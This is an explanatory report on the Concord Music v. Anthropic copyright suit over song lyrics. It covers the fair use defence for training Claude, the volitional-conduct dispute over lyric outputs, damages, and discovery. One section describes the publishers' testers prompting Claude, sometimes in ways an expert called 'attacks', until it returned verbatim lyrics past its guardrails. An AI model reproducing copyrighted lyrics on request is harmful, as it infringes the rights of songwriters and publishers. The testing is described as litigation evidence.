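# Anthropic's fair use and volitional conduct defenses in Concord v. Anthropic

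## The lawsuit and the claims Anthropic had to answer

Eight music publishers filed *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a US copyright lawsuit over song lyrics, in October 2023. The defendant, Anthropic, is the San Francisco company that develops Claude, a series of large language models (programs that write text in reply to a typed request, or prompt). The publishers accuse Anthropic of copying their lyrics both when it gathered text to train Claude and when Claude returned lyrics to people who asked for them. Anthropic's two main defenses are fair use and the volitional conduct requirement. It argues that training Claude on lyrics is fair use, an exception in copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It applies the volitional conduct requirement to the lyrics in Claude's answers. Under that requirement, only the party that caused the copying is a direct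 infringer, and Anthropic argues that this is the person who wrote the prompt. Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court for the Northern District of California heard argument in October 2026. No decision had been reported by early November.

Music publishers control rights in compositions (words and music), while record labels usually control the recordings. Six of the eight plaintiffs in Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) belong to Universal Music Publishing Group. The other two are Concord, an independent publisher in Nashville with rights in over 800,000 works, and ABKCO, which holds rights in songs by Sam Cooke and by Mick Jagger and Keith Richards. All eight earn money by licensing lyrics, including to lyrics websites. The case appeared to be the music industry's first against a generative AI company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Suit Says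 Anthropic AI Model Copies Song Lyrics* (2023). The amended complaint listed 500 songs, and the number was 499 by the time of Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Copying in training and copying in output

The complaint describes training in four steps. First, Anthropic collects text in bulk, either by scraping websites or by taking collections that others have scraped. Second, it cleans the text, for example by removing duplicates and offensive language. Third, it copies the text into computer memory, splits it into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks, averaging about 3.5 characters) and uses them to set the values of the billions of numbers that make up the model. Fourth, it refines the model with feedback from people and other AI. The publishers say that Anthropic made new copies of their lyrics during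 this process, starting with the scraping. They point to Common Crawl, a large dataset of web pages that includes pages from lyrics sites such as genius.com and azlyrics.com.

According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, Anthropic says it trained Claude on the publishers' lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works. The dispute over training is therefore almost entirely about whether the copying was lawful.

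To support its claims about Claude's output, the complaint compared Claude's answers with the official lyrics. When asked for the lyrics to Katy Perry's "Roar", Claude returned nearly all of them. It did the same for Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive", with a word missing from the first line and a different opening to one verse. The publishers also alleged that Claude produced their lyrics when users asked for something else, such as a new song on a given topic or the chords of an existing one. In their 2026 motion, they said their investigation had drawn verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics from Claude for each of the 499 works.

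A language model can reproduce lyrics without holding a file of songs. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the model uses to calculate how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and calculates again. During training, the developer's software runs the model on real text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more likely. A famous lyric appears on many web pages in nearly the same words, so training repeatedly raises the probability of the same tokens, until the first line makes the second almost certain, and so on to the last chorus. Researchers call this memorization. Reproducing a whole lyric without error requires probabilities very close to 100% if the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. For a lyric of 400 tokens, if the right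 token has a probability of 99% every time, the chance of reproducing the whole lyric is 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 2%. At 99.9%, it is about 67%. The publishers allege that some of Anthropic's cofounders knew that language models memorize a lot of their training text and "regurgitate" it. Judge Lee recited this allegation in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025).

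The law treats training and output as separate acts, so a court could find that Anthropic was allowed to train on a lyric and still hold it liable for reproducing that lyric for a user.

### The four counts

A person or company is directly liable for doing something that the Copyright Act reserves to the copyright owner. The publishers base their claim on four such acts: reproducing a work, preparing derivative works from it, distributing copies and displaying it publicly. A direct infringer is liable even without knowing that the act was unlawful, though knowledge can raise the damages.

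Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's infringement, and it can be contributory or vicarious. The US District Court for the Northern District of California defined both forms in the same order. A contributory infringer knows of another's infringement and either materially contributes to it or induces it. A vicarious infringer has the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. Both forms require that someone else infringed directly. The publishers therefore pleaded the output claims in more than one way. The claim is for direct infringement if Anthropic makes the copy when Claude returns a lyric, but Anthropic can only be secondarily liable if the user makes it.

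| Count | What the publishers allege | Anthropic's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| I. Direct infringement, in training | Anthropic copied the lyrics to build Claude | Fair use |
| I. Direct infringement, in output | Anthropic reproduced, distributed and displayed the lyrics through Claude | The person who writes the prompt makes the copy |
| II. Contributory infringement | Anthropic knowingly helped users infringe | The publishers identify no specific infringement by users that Anthropic knew of |
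| III. Vicarious infringement | Anthropic profited from users' infringement and could have stopped it | The publishers identify no infringing users, and no direct financial benefit to Anthropic |
| IV. Removal of copyright management information | Anthropic stripped out titles, names and notices | The publishers have shown no removal |

Judge Lee dismissed Counts II and III in March 2025 but let amended versions proceed that October. The publishers moved to drop both counts in April 2026.

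Count IV rests on a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act forbids intentionally removing copyright management information (the title, author, owner and similar details attached to a work) if the remover knows, or has reason to know, that this will help or hide infringement. The publishers allege that Anthropic chose a text extraction tool called Newspaper over a rival, jusText, because Newspaper stripped out copyright notices more thoroughly. Judge Lee first dismissed the count because the publishers had not alleged specific facts about intent, as the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025). In October 2025 she let it go ahead because the new allegations, if true, supported an inference that Anthropic had reason to know the removal would conceal its own infringement.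 She did not decide whether the allegations were true. Anthropic has moved for judgment on this count, but the publishers' 2026 motion does not cover it.

### Fair use and the burden of proof

Section 107 of the Copyright Act names four factors for a court to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount and substantiality of the part used, in relation to the whole work;
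4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The Supreme Court has told judges to explore all four fair use factors and weigh the results together in light of copyright's purposes. Much of the argument under the first factor is about whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.

Fair use is an affirmative defense, so the party claiming it must prove it. The publishers' motion cites the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Lee, for that rule. Volitional conduct concerns causation, which a copyright owner must prove as part of showing direct infringement, and the publishers argue it as part of their own case. If the evidence were evenly balanced, Anthropic would therefore lose on harm to the lyrics market, and the publishers would lose on who caused a particular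 copy. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can give only where no material fact is in dispute.

### The money

A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages, an award within limits that Congress has set, instead of proving an actual loss. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act puts the range at $750 to $30,000 per work and raises the ceiling to $150,000 where the infringement was willful. The complaint alleges willfulness and asks for the top figure. For the works in suit, that comes to:

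499 works × $150,000 = $74,850,000

Without willful infringement, the maximum award would be $14,970,000, and the minimum is $374,250. Statutory damages are set per work, so a thousand outputs of the same song would not multiply the award. Count IV could add as much as $25,000 per violation, or another $12,475,000 if the court found one violation for each song.

These sums are small for Anthropic. The publishers put its value at $380 billion in their March 2026 motion, and $74.85 million is about 0.02% of that. The other remedies requested in the complaint may matter more: a permanent injunction, an accounting of Claude's training data and methods, and the court-supervised destruction of all infringing copies in Anthropic's possession. Whether a trained model is itself such a copy would be a separate dispute.

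### From Nashville to San Jose

The publishers sued in federal court in Nashville on October 18, 2023 (case 3:23-cv-01092). On November 16 they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind Anthropic while the case went on. According to Cleary Gottlieb's law firm note *Anthropic Wins Transfer to California in AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2024), they wanted effective guardrails against infringing output and a ban on using unauthorized copies of the lyrics to train future models. Anthropic (2024) filed its opposition on January 16, 2024.

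Anthropic also objected to being sued in Tennessee. The complaint had relied on Anthropic's users and customers in the state, and on the publishers' own offices there. On June 24, 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw held that the publishers had failed to prove personal jurisdiction, meaning the court's authority over Anthropic. The judge transferred the case to California rather than dismissing it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins California Transfer for Lyrics Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). Seven months had passed without a decision on the injunction, and the docket in Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024) shows that the publishers had filed a motion to ask about its status. The California court received the file on June 26, and Judge Lee now hears the case in San Jose under number 5:24-cv-03811.

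The main steps since then:

- August 15, 2024: Anthropic moved to dismiss every count except direct infringement.
- January 2025: the court approved an agreement on guardrails, measures meant to stop Claude from returning copyrighted lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) gives the date.
- March 2025: Judge Lee denied the preliminary injunction and, on March 26, dismissed Counts II to IV with leave to amend, meaning that the publishers could plead them again.
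- April 25, 2025: the publishers filed an amended complaint. Anthropic moved against the same three counts on May 9.
- October 6, 2025: Judge Lee denied that motion, and all four counts stood.
- October 8, 2025: the judge refused to let the publishers add piracy claims. She found that they had failed to investigate Anthropic's downloading of works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*.
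- March 23, 2026: the publishers moved for partial summary judgment on direct infringement and fair use.
- April 20, 2026: Anthropic opposed that motion and filed its own. It filed a corrected version two days later.
- Later in April 2026: Judge Lee paused this case and two related ones for 90 days, partly because of the publishers' late move to drop Counts II and III. The pause pushed the summary judgment hearing from July 15 to October 21, as set out in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026).
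- October 21, 2026: the judge heard the motions in a daylong session, which Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* covered. A second hearing followed on October 30, the subject of Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Outside groups filed briefs on both sides of the summary judgment motions. According to a list kept by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the National Music Publishers Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Authors Guild support the publishers, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, several technology trade groups and a group of copyright professors support Anthropic. The blog's author discloses having taken part in a professors' brief for Anthropic.

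The refusal of October 2025 led publishers from the same three groups to file a second suit on January 28, 2026, over more than 20,000 songs. They alleged that Anthropic had downloaded lyrics from pirate libraries, and sought more than $3 billion. On November 4, 2026, a judge dismissed claims in the second suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with leave to amend, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic's motion had not challenged the claims that it torrented lyrics and trained on them. The music company BMG has also sued Anthropic, over 493 compositions. Sony and Warner have sued too, in a case Hong described in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (2026).

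## Whether training Claude on lyrics is fair use

Anthropic has defended its training with largely the same argument since January 2024: it copied lyrics to teach a model how language works, which is not why songwriters wrote them. The publishers accept that Claude can do many things unrelated to songs, but they say it reproduces and reworks their lyrics and uses them to write new ones that compete with them. Most of the argument over the four fair use factors follows from this disagreement about what Anthropic used the lyrics for.

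### The purpose of the copying

In its 2024 brief, Anthropic argued under the first fair use factor that training literally transforms lyrics, because the model keeps weights derived from their tokens, not the songs themselves. It also argued that the lyrics serve a new purpose as part of a dataset for teaching a neural network human language. Anthropic is a for-profit company, but it pointed out that the Supreme Court has called many common fair uses commercial.

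Anthropic relied on cases about intermediate copying, in which a developer makes copies to build something else. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed the game company Accolade to copy Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of books for a searchable database. In both cases the public received something other than the copied work. Accolade sold its own games, and Google showed readers short snippets. These precedents fit Anthropic less well where Claude returned a song's full lyrics.

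The publishers' main authority is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made a print from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and Warhol's foundation later licensed the print to a magazine. Goldsmith also licensed photographs to magazines. The Supreme Court held that the first factor favored Goldsmith, even though the print looked different from the photograph. It told judges to examine the specific use the copyright owner objects to, and to weigh any difference in purpose against the commercial nature of that use. If the original and the copy are used for much the same purpose and the copier's use is commercial, the factor will probably weigh against the copier, "absent some other justification for copying".

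Both sides rely on the instruction to look at the specific use but apply it differently. Concord Music Group and the other publishers say it rules out a defense of AI training in general, because the judge must ask what Anthropic did with their lyrics. They argue that no evidence connects training on lyrics with Claude's ability to write code or interpret radiology images. Anthropic answered in September 2026 that the publishers were wrongly merging training and output into one use, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). *Warhol* gives that separation some support, because the Supreme Court ruled only on the license to the magazine and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been free to make the print. However, the publishers claim that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could answer requests for them, and if they prove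 that, the outputs are evidence of what the training was for.

The publishers' evidence includes a dataset that Anthropic published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale* (2026), the publishers say the dataset contains requests for lyrics to songs in the lawsuit, and that Anthropic's human reviewers chose answers with accurate lyrics over those with inaccurate ones. They also cite an internal August 2023 memo containing the words "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", and testimony by cofounder Benjamin Mann that certain content is "worth memorizing".

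The reviewers' choices are the most direct evidence here, because developers collect such choices to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. But reviewers work at the refinement stage, after the developer has gathered its web text, so their choices do not settle why Anthropic copied the lyrics. The memo is evidence that Anthropic knew about memorization, which is different from wanting it. Anthropic says that reproducing lyrics cannot have been the purpose of training, because lyrics are free online and Claude has guardrails against returning them. Evidence of intentions can help either side only so far, because in *Warhol* the Supreme Court treated purpose as an objective question about what the copier did with the work.

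### Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics

Anthropic said in 2024 that the lyrics were a byproduct of collecting text from the web, and that it neither sought them out nor gave them extra weight. One copy of each of the 499 works, at 400 tokens apiece, comes to about 200,000 tokens, or 0.00002% of a trillion. The real share is higher because a popular lyric appears on the web many times. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, declared under oath that the company had "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically, and that similar types of works were "fungible", or interchangeable, for training the model.

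In August 2026 the publishers argued that Anthropic has no justification under *Warhol* for copying their lyrics because, by its own account, it has no particular need for them, as summarized in PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic replied that building a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the internet.

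These statements are compatible. Anthropic could have left out any one song, or almost any other single text it collected, without a noticeable effect on Claude, but it could not have built Claude without billions of texts. Google did not need any particular book for its database either.

The publishers have a stronger argument if the question is about lyrics as a category, because a developer could try to exclude the main lyrics sites and keep the rest of the web. Anthropic gave a reason for not doing so in 2024, when it said that a model can respond sensibly to questions about rap music only if it has seen examples. This is a real need for lyrics, but not obviously for the publishers' lyrics if one lyric is as good as another and some are in the public domain or available under license. Anthropic's reason also ties the copying more closely to songs than the general aim of teaching language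 does.

How much justification Anthropic needs for copying lyrics depends on its purpose in copying them. The publishers rely on a passage in *Warhol* about commercial uses that have the same purpose as the original, or a very similar one. If Judge Lee finds that training has a very different purpose, it will matter less that Anthropic had no special need for lyrics.

### Creative works, copied whole

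The second factor favors the publishers, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Leadsinger v. BMG* (2008) that song lyrics are within the core of copyright protection. Anthropic answers that this factor rarely decides a case, and that it used the lyrics to teach Claude language patterns, not for their creative elements.

On the third factor, Anthropic does not claim to have copied only part of each lyric, but argues that a copier may take a whole work when its purpose requires it. Courts accepted this argument for HathiTrust, a digital library that needed complete scans to make books searchable. The third factor therefore depends heavily on the first, since copying a whole lyric may be reasonable for teaching a model language but is hard to defend for showing people the lyric.

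### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two other judges on Judge Lee's court ruled on the use of books to train language models. Both found this use highly transformative, but neither ruling binds Judge Lee.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was a class action by authors. According to the court's *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate sites, and had also bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased copies for a permanent digital library. Stocking the library with pirated copies was not fair use, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Judge Lee kept that last issue out of the lyrics case by refusing to admit the piracy claims.

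In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he expected copyright owners with better evidence to win many such cases.

Neither case involved evidence that the model had given users substantially similar copies of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Alsup wrote that if it had, "this would be a different case". Judge Chhabria thought it would be easier to find market harm from a model that could regurgitate the books. The publishers argue that their case is different because Claude returned lyrics for every work in suit, though Anthropic disputes who caused those copies. Judge Lee could still follow *Bartz* on training and treat the outputs as a separate infringement. The outputs would affect whether training is fair use only if the publishers show that they reveal the purpose of the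 training or add to the market harm it causes.

The publishers also fault both rulings for considering text in general instead of asking how the developers used the particular works or whether they needed them. They add that Judge Alsup did not weigh the commercial nature of the training.

### Harm to the market for lyrics

Under the fourth factor, a court considers both the sales an owner has already lost and what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Anthropic bears the burden of proof, but the result in *Kadrey* shows that copyright owners should not rely on that. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, concludes from the case that plaintiffs must build market evidence, particularly on indirect substitution and dilution. The publishers allege three kinds of harm.

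The first is substitution. The publishers license lyrics to LyricFind and Musixmatch, which sublicense them to search engines and websites. People use these services to look up a song, identify one from a few remembered lines, or find a translation, and the publishers say Claude has answered requests of each kind with their lyrics. They also license lyrics for sheet music, karaoke products and greeting cards, and say Claude supplies similar material without a license. Anthropic said in 2024 that nobody would give up a karaoke license because a model had trained on the song. In September 2026 it cited an expert's analysis that found Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics.

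That analysis, if sound, is useful evidence about the market so far, but weaker evidence about a future in which every AI company returns lyrics without paying. Anthropic also gains little from lyrics being free to read online, because licensed sites have paid for them.

The second alleged harm is market dilution. Streaming services such as Spotify divide a fixed pool of money among rightsholders in proportion to streams. The publishers cite an estimate by the streaming service Deezer that by January 2026 it was receiving over 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day, and that such tracks accounted for 3% of its streams. If those streams came on top of existing ones and earned royalties at the same rate, a song that received 1% of the pool would now receive 0.97%. Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution, say music publishers* quotes the publishers as saying that AI songs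 made with tools like Claude are also climbing the Billboard charts.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether this kind of harm counts. Judge Alsup compared it to the competition from teaching schoolchildren to write well, which copyright law does not prevent. Judge Chhabria thought that a model able to produce endless competing works could destroy the incentive to write, and that dilution would often make the fourth factor favor the copyright owner. The US Copyright Office has also called dilution a serious risk.

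Anthropic agrees with Judge Alsup. In its April 2026 brief, it likened training to a person reading and rereading books and lyrics, and argued that fair use is about "substitution, not competition", as quoted in Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). On this view, a new song causes market harm that weighs against fair use only if it replaces a particular old one.

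Anthropic can also point to Universal Music Group's statement to investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The publishers reply that they only have to show that harm would be likely if the use became widespread. That is a fair answer about future harm, but Universal's statement still makes it difficult to claim that serious harm has already happened.

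The Deezer figure also does not show how many of the tracks have lyrics by Claude, or whether Claude would write worse lyrics if Anthropic had not trained it on the publishers' songs. When the publishers discuss justification, they stress Anthropic's statements that it did not need their works. But to show that training on those works caused dilution, they need the works to have made some difference to the songs Claude can write. They could try to resolve this tension by treating all lyrics together, since the fourth factor considers widespread copying.

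The third alleged harm is the loss of fees for training licenses. Anthropic argued in 2024 that no developer could license enough text for a general-purpose model, because the billions of texts have too many owners. It also called the claimed loss circular, because anyone who makes fair use of a work avoids a fee the owner would have liked to charge. If courts counted that fee as harm, the fourth factor would always favor the owner. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the claim for lost training fees.

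The publishers now have more evidence of a licensing market than they offered in 2024. They say that copyright owners have made hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that they have themselves licensed works for training to Udio and Klay Vision. The Udio and Klay Vision deals make it harder to say that nobody pays to train on songs, but both are AI music companies, so the deals are only indirect evidence that a developer could license everything a general-purpose model needs.

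The Association of American Publishers, the Authors Guild and others argued in a friend-of-the-court brief for the publishers that unauthorized training is not transformative and interferes with copyright owners who are signing licensing deals, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026).

### The Ross decision

The publishers point to Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a case that the AI developer lost. Ross copied headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters's research service Westlaw to train a rival legal search tool. A federal court in Delaware held in 2025 that this was not transformative, because Ross had taken the headnotes to make it easier to build a competing product. The publishers say Anthropic likewise took lyrics to build a tool that competes with them.

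On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, also ruled against Ross on fair use (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The ruling strengthens the publishers' argument that training is not automatically fair use. It came three weeks after Anthropic's reply, so the main summary judgment briefs could not discuss it.

The Third Circuit, however, distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, and its decisions do not bind a judge in California. Ross's tool also had a single purpose, the same as Westlaw's, while Claude competes with lyrics services in only a small part of what it does. The comparison with Ross is strongest if Judge Lee considers only that part.

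### Judge Lee's treatment of the defense

Judge Lee denied the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction in March 2025 without deciding whether training was fair use. The publishers had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. They argued that Anthropic was diminishing their licensing market, but Judge Lee was not persuaded. Brittain (2025), reporting for Reuters, quoted the judge's objection that the publishers wanted the court to define a market for training licenses while "the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled".

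Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the judge as noting that the publishers' own evidence indicated this market had grown during the lawsuit. That counted against an injunction, because a court could use existing licenses to calculate damages. At summary judgment, this growth may help the publishers, who now have to persuade the judge that the market is real and that losing it counts as harm.

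At the October 21, 2026 hearing, Judge Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defense and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, Law360 reported. The publishers argue that mash-ups of their lyrics are unlicensed commercial remixes, which are not fair use under *Warhol* merely because they add new words. If the judge disagrees, the publishers can no longer rely on the mash-ups, but they can still rely on the verbatim copies. The judge also asked how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case.

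The problem remained on October 30, when Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and expressed an "overarching concern" about not getting clear answers on the categories of output at issue, according to Law360.

These categories of output raise different legal questions. A complete lyric can replace a licensed copy. A song that mixes old lines with new ones may infringe the right to prepare derivative works. An entirely new song copies no protected words, so it can harm the publishers only through dilution, and a computer program does not compete with lyrics. If Judge Lee infers the purpose of training from Claude's outputs, the result could depend on how much weight each category gets.

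## Who makes the copy when Claude returns lyrics

Anthropic's main defense for the lyrics in Claude's answers is that the people who typed the prompts made the copies, and that many of them were working for the publishers.

### What volitional conduct means

The volitional conduct requirement is about causation, not intention. The Ninth Circuit applied it in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Giganews ran servers for Usenet, a network of online discussion groups where people had shared Perfect 10's photographs. The court held that Giganews was not a direct infringer because its servers automatically stored and passed on whatever users posted.

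In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the same court said a plaintiff can prove volitional conduct by showing that the defendant exercised control over the copying, beyond the general operation of its website; selected material for upload, download, transmission or storage; or instigated the copying, storage or distribution. VHT, which photographed houses for sale, had sued Zillow, which runs a property website. Zillow was not directly liable for photographs that its listing pages published automatically from other companies' feeds, but it was directly liable for those its staff had selected and tagged for a searchable home design section.

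Both cases involved uploaded files. But when Claude returns a lyric, the user has supplied only a request, and Anthropic's model supplies the words. Each side can therefore argue that something the other did caused the copy.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's January 2024 brief argued from four premises:

1. A direct infringer must have caused the copy.
2. The person who prompts Claude causes the copy in its answer.
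3. The only people shown to have prompted Claude for these lyrics were the publishers and their agents.
4. A copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright.

Anthropic is not the direct infringer if the first two premises are true, and nobody infringed if all four are. Anthropic added that the rights to distribute and display a work cover only public distribution and display, and that Claude had shown these lyrics only to the publishers' side.

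The second premise matters most. If Anthropic caused the copies, the publishers' inability to infringe their own copyrights does not help it.

To support that premise, Anthropic relied on *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. The cable company Cablevision offered a remote video recorder. Customers picked a program, and Cablevision's equipment saved it on hard drives the company controlled. The court held that the customers made the recordings, even though Cablevision owned the machines and chose which channels they could record. Anthropic says a person who asks Claude for a lyric is in the same position as a customer who presses "record".

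The comparison with Cablevision helps Anthropic answer the charge that it chose Claude's training text, because Cablevision's choice of channels did not make it the copier. The comparison is weaker for Claude's output, because a Claude user may get a lyric without asking for it, while a Cablevision customer always chose the program.

Anthropic also had to address *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), in which a Polish broadcaster streamed shows from its website to viewers in the United States. The federal appeals court in Washington held the broadcaster directly liable, even though the viewers chose what to watch. Anthropic says its case is different because the broadcaster stored complete copies and delivered them automatically on demand, while Claude has no such library. The publishers' own expert, Ben Zhao, agreed that a model like Claude is not a simple database.

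That is a real technical difference, but its legal importance depends on how reliably Claude returned lyrics. If a model returns the same lyric nearly every time someone asks for it, it works much like a library for that lyric, however it stores the information.

### The publishers' test prompts

A company called BCGuardian did at least some of the testing. It sent requests through Claude's web console and its API (the interface software developers use) and recorded the answers. The publishers and their agents were obtaining lyrics this way by June 2023, four months before they sued. Anthropic says they had agreed to terms of service that forbid attempts to elicit infringing content.

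Zhao called some of these efforts "attacks", a word Anthropic repeats throughout its brief. Computer scientists use the word for any deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, so a judge can't infer from it how difficult the attempt was. Zhao's concession that "getting consistent results of this sort from Claude is unlikely" is more useful to Anthropic. Zhao's exhibits also showed Claude refusing to provide "I Will Survive", though the complaint includes an example of Claude returning that song's lyrics.

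By the time of their 2026 motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers had obtained matching lyrics for all 499 works by asking Claude for them directly. They also cited dozens of less direct prompts that produced their lyrics. Robert Leonard, a linguist they hired, compared Claude's answers with the official lyrics and found substantially verbatim overlap.

This is good evidence that Claude could reproduce every one of the songs, but not that it usually did. Suppose a request succeeds half the time and the tester tries each song ten times. The chance of at least one success for a given song is:

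1 − 0.5^10 = 99.9%

A tester could therefore get lyrics for nearly every song from a model that refused half of all requests. A judge couldn't tell how reliable Claude was without knowing how many attempts failed.

Anthropic asked for that information several times. According to the legal research service Midpage, the publishers had handed over nearly 5,000 prompt-output pairs they relied on in their pleadings but withheld unused ones as privileged. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles evidence disputes in the case, denied Anthropic's request for the rest but left it free to ask again.

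That autumn the magistrate judge required the publishers to disclose how many of 15,000 prompts and outputs were their own, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered guardrails or otherwise failed (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*, 2025). The parties' *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) refers to the same three counts for a larger sample of 5 million records.

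Anthropic still wanted the prompts themselves. Atkins (2025), in *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data*, reported that the publishers called this Anthropic's third attempt to get around the protection for lawyers' preparatory work. The magistrate judge then granted part of the request, according to Ground News' *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part*. The publishers had to produce their investigators' and client witnesses' prompts and outputs from after the suit began, but not their attorneys' prompts or anything from the investigation before the suit. The pre-suit records were Anthropic's best way to check how Claude behaved before the company added guardrails in response to the lawsuit.

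### How often ordinary users ask for lyrics

Anthropic said in 2024 that its typical users do not ask Claude for existing lyrics. It argued that people use Claude to edit drafts, solve problems and write emails, and can find lyrics faster with a web browser. This is plausible for most use, but a small share of a very large number of prompts could still be requests for lyrics.

In March 2025 the publishers were seeking Anthropic's records of every prompt that asked Claude for lyrics and every output that contained them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Disagree on Prompt Discovery Scope* (2025). Magistrate Judge van Keulen (2025) instead ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample. The sample had to include records from before and after the suit and keep each prompt with its output.

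The parties then disagreed about the sample's size, with the publishers proposing 24.5 million records and Anthropic 1 million, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Concord Music v. Anthropic dispute sampling protocol* (2025) reported. Anthropic wanted to assume that 0.006% of records were relevant, according to the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025). The publishers objected that no single rate could cover so many types of prompt and output.

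The magistrate judge settled on 5 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). The judge also struck part of a declaration by Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, because it contained an AI-generated citation. The judge said this undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

At Anthropic's assumed rate, the three sample sizes would be expected to yield these numbers of relevant records:

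| Sample | Expected relevant records | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic's proposal) | 60 | ±25% |
| 5 million (the order) | 300 | ±11% |
| 24.5 million (the publishers' proposal) | 1,470 | ±5% |

Even the smallest sample could show that requests for lyrics are rare, but none of the samples would be good for finding out which of the 499 songs ordinary users had obtained. A sample with 300 relevant records has fewer than one per song, even before excluding requests for songs that are not in the case.

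The 0.006% figure is an assumption used to choose a sample size, not a measurement of how people use Claude. If it were right, a billion prompts would still contain 60,000 relevant ones. The rate matters less to the publishers' claim than whether each song was infringed at all, because statutory damages are set per work.

The publishers also told the magistrate judge that an Anthropic founder had used Claude to look for their lyrics. They alleged that Anthropic's guardrails had detected users asking for lyrics and notified the company, an allegation Judge Lee accepted as true only to decide a motion to dismiss, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.

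Anthropic's wording has become more cautious. In 2024 it said the publishers' efforts were the only evidence of infringing output. In its April 2026 motion, according to PayAuthors, it said the publishers' agents had prompted "many" of the outputs at issue. If ordinary users prompted the others, the third premise doesn't cover those outputs, and Anthropic needs the second premise to win on them.

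In July 2026 a federal judge in California told Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). Half are from before January 28, the day the publishers filed their second suit, and half are from between that date and March 24.

### The guardrails and the agreement of December 2024

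Anthropic says it has tried since the beginning to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted text. In its 2024 brief, Anthropic described limits on what the model can output and training that teaches Claude to recognize and refuse requests for such text. It called these measures generally effective but not perfect, and said it had added more after the publishers sued.

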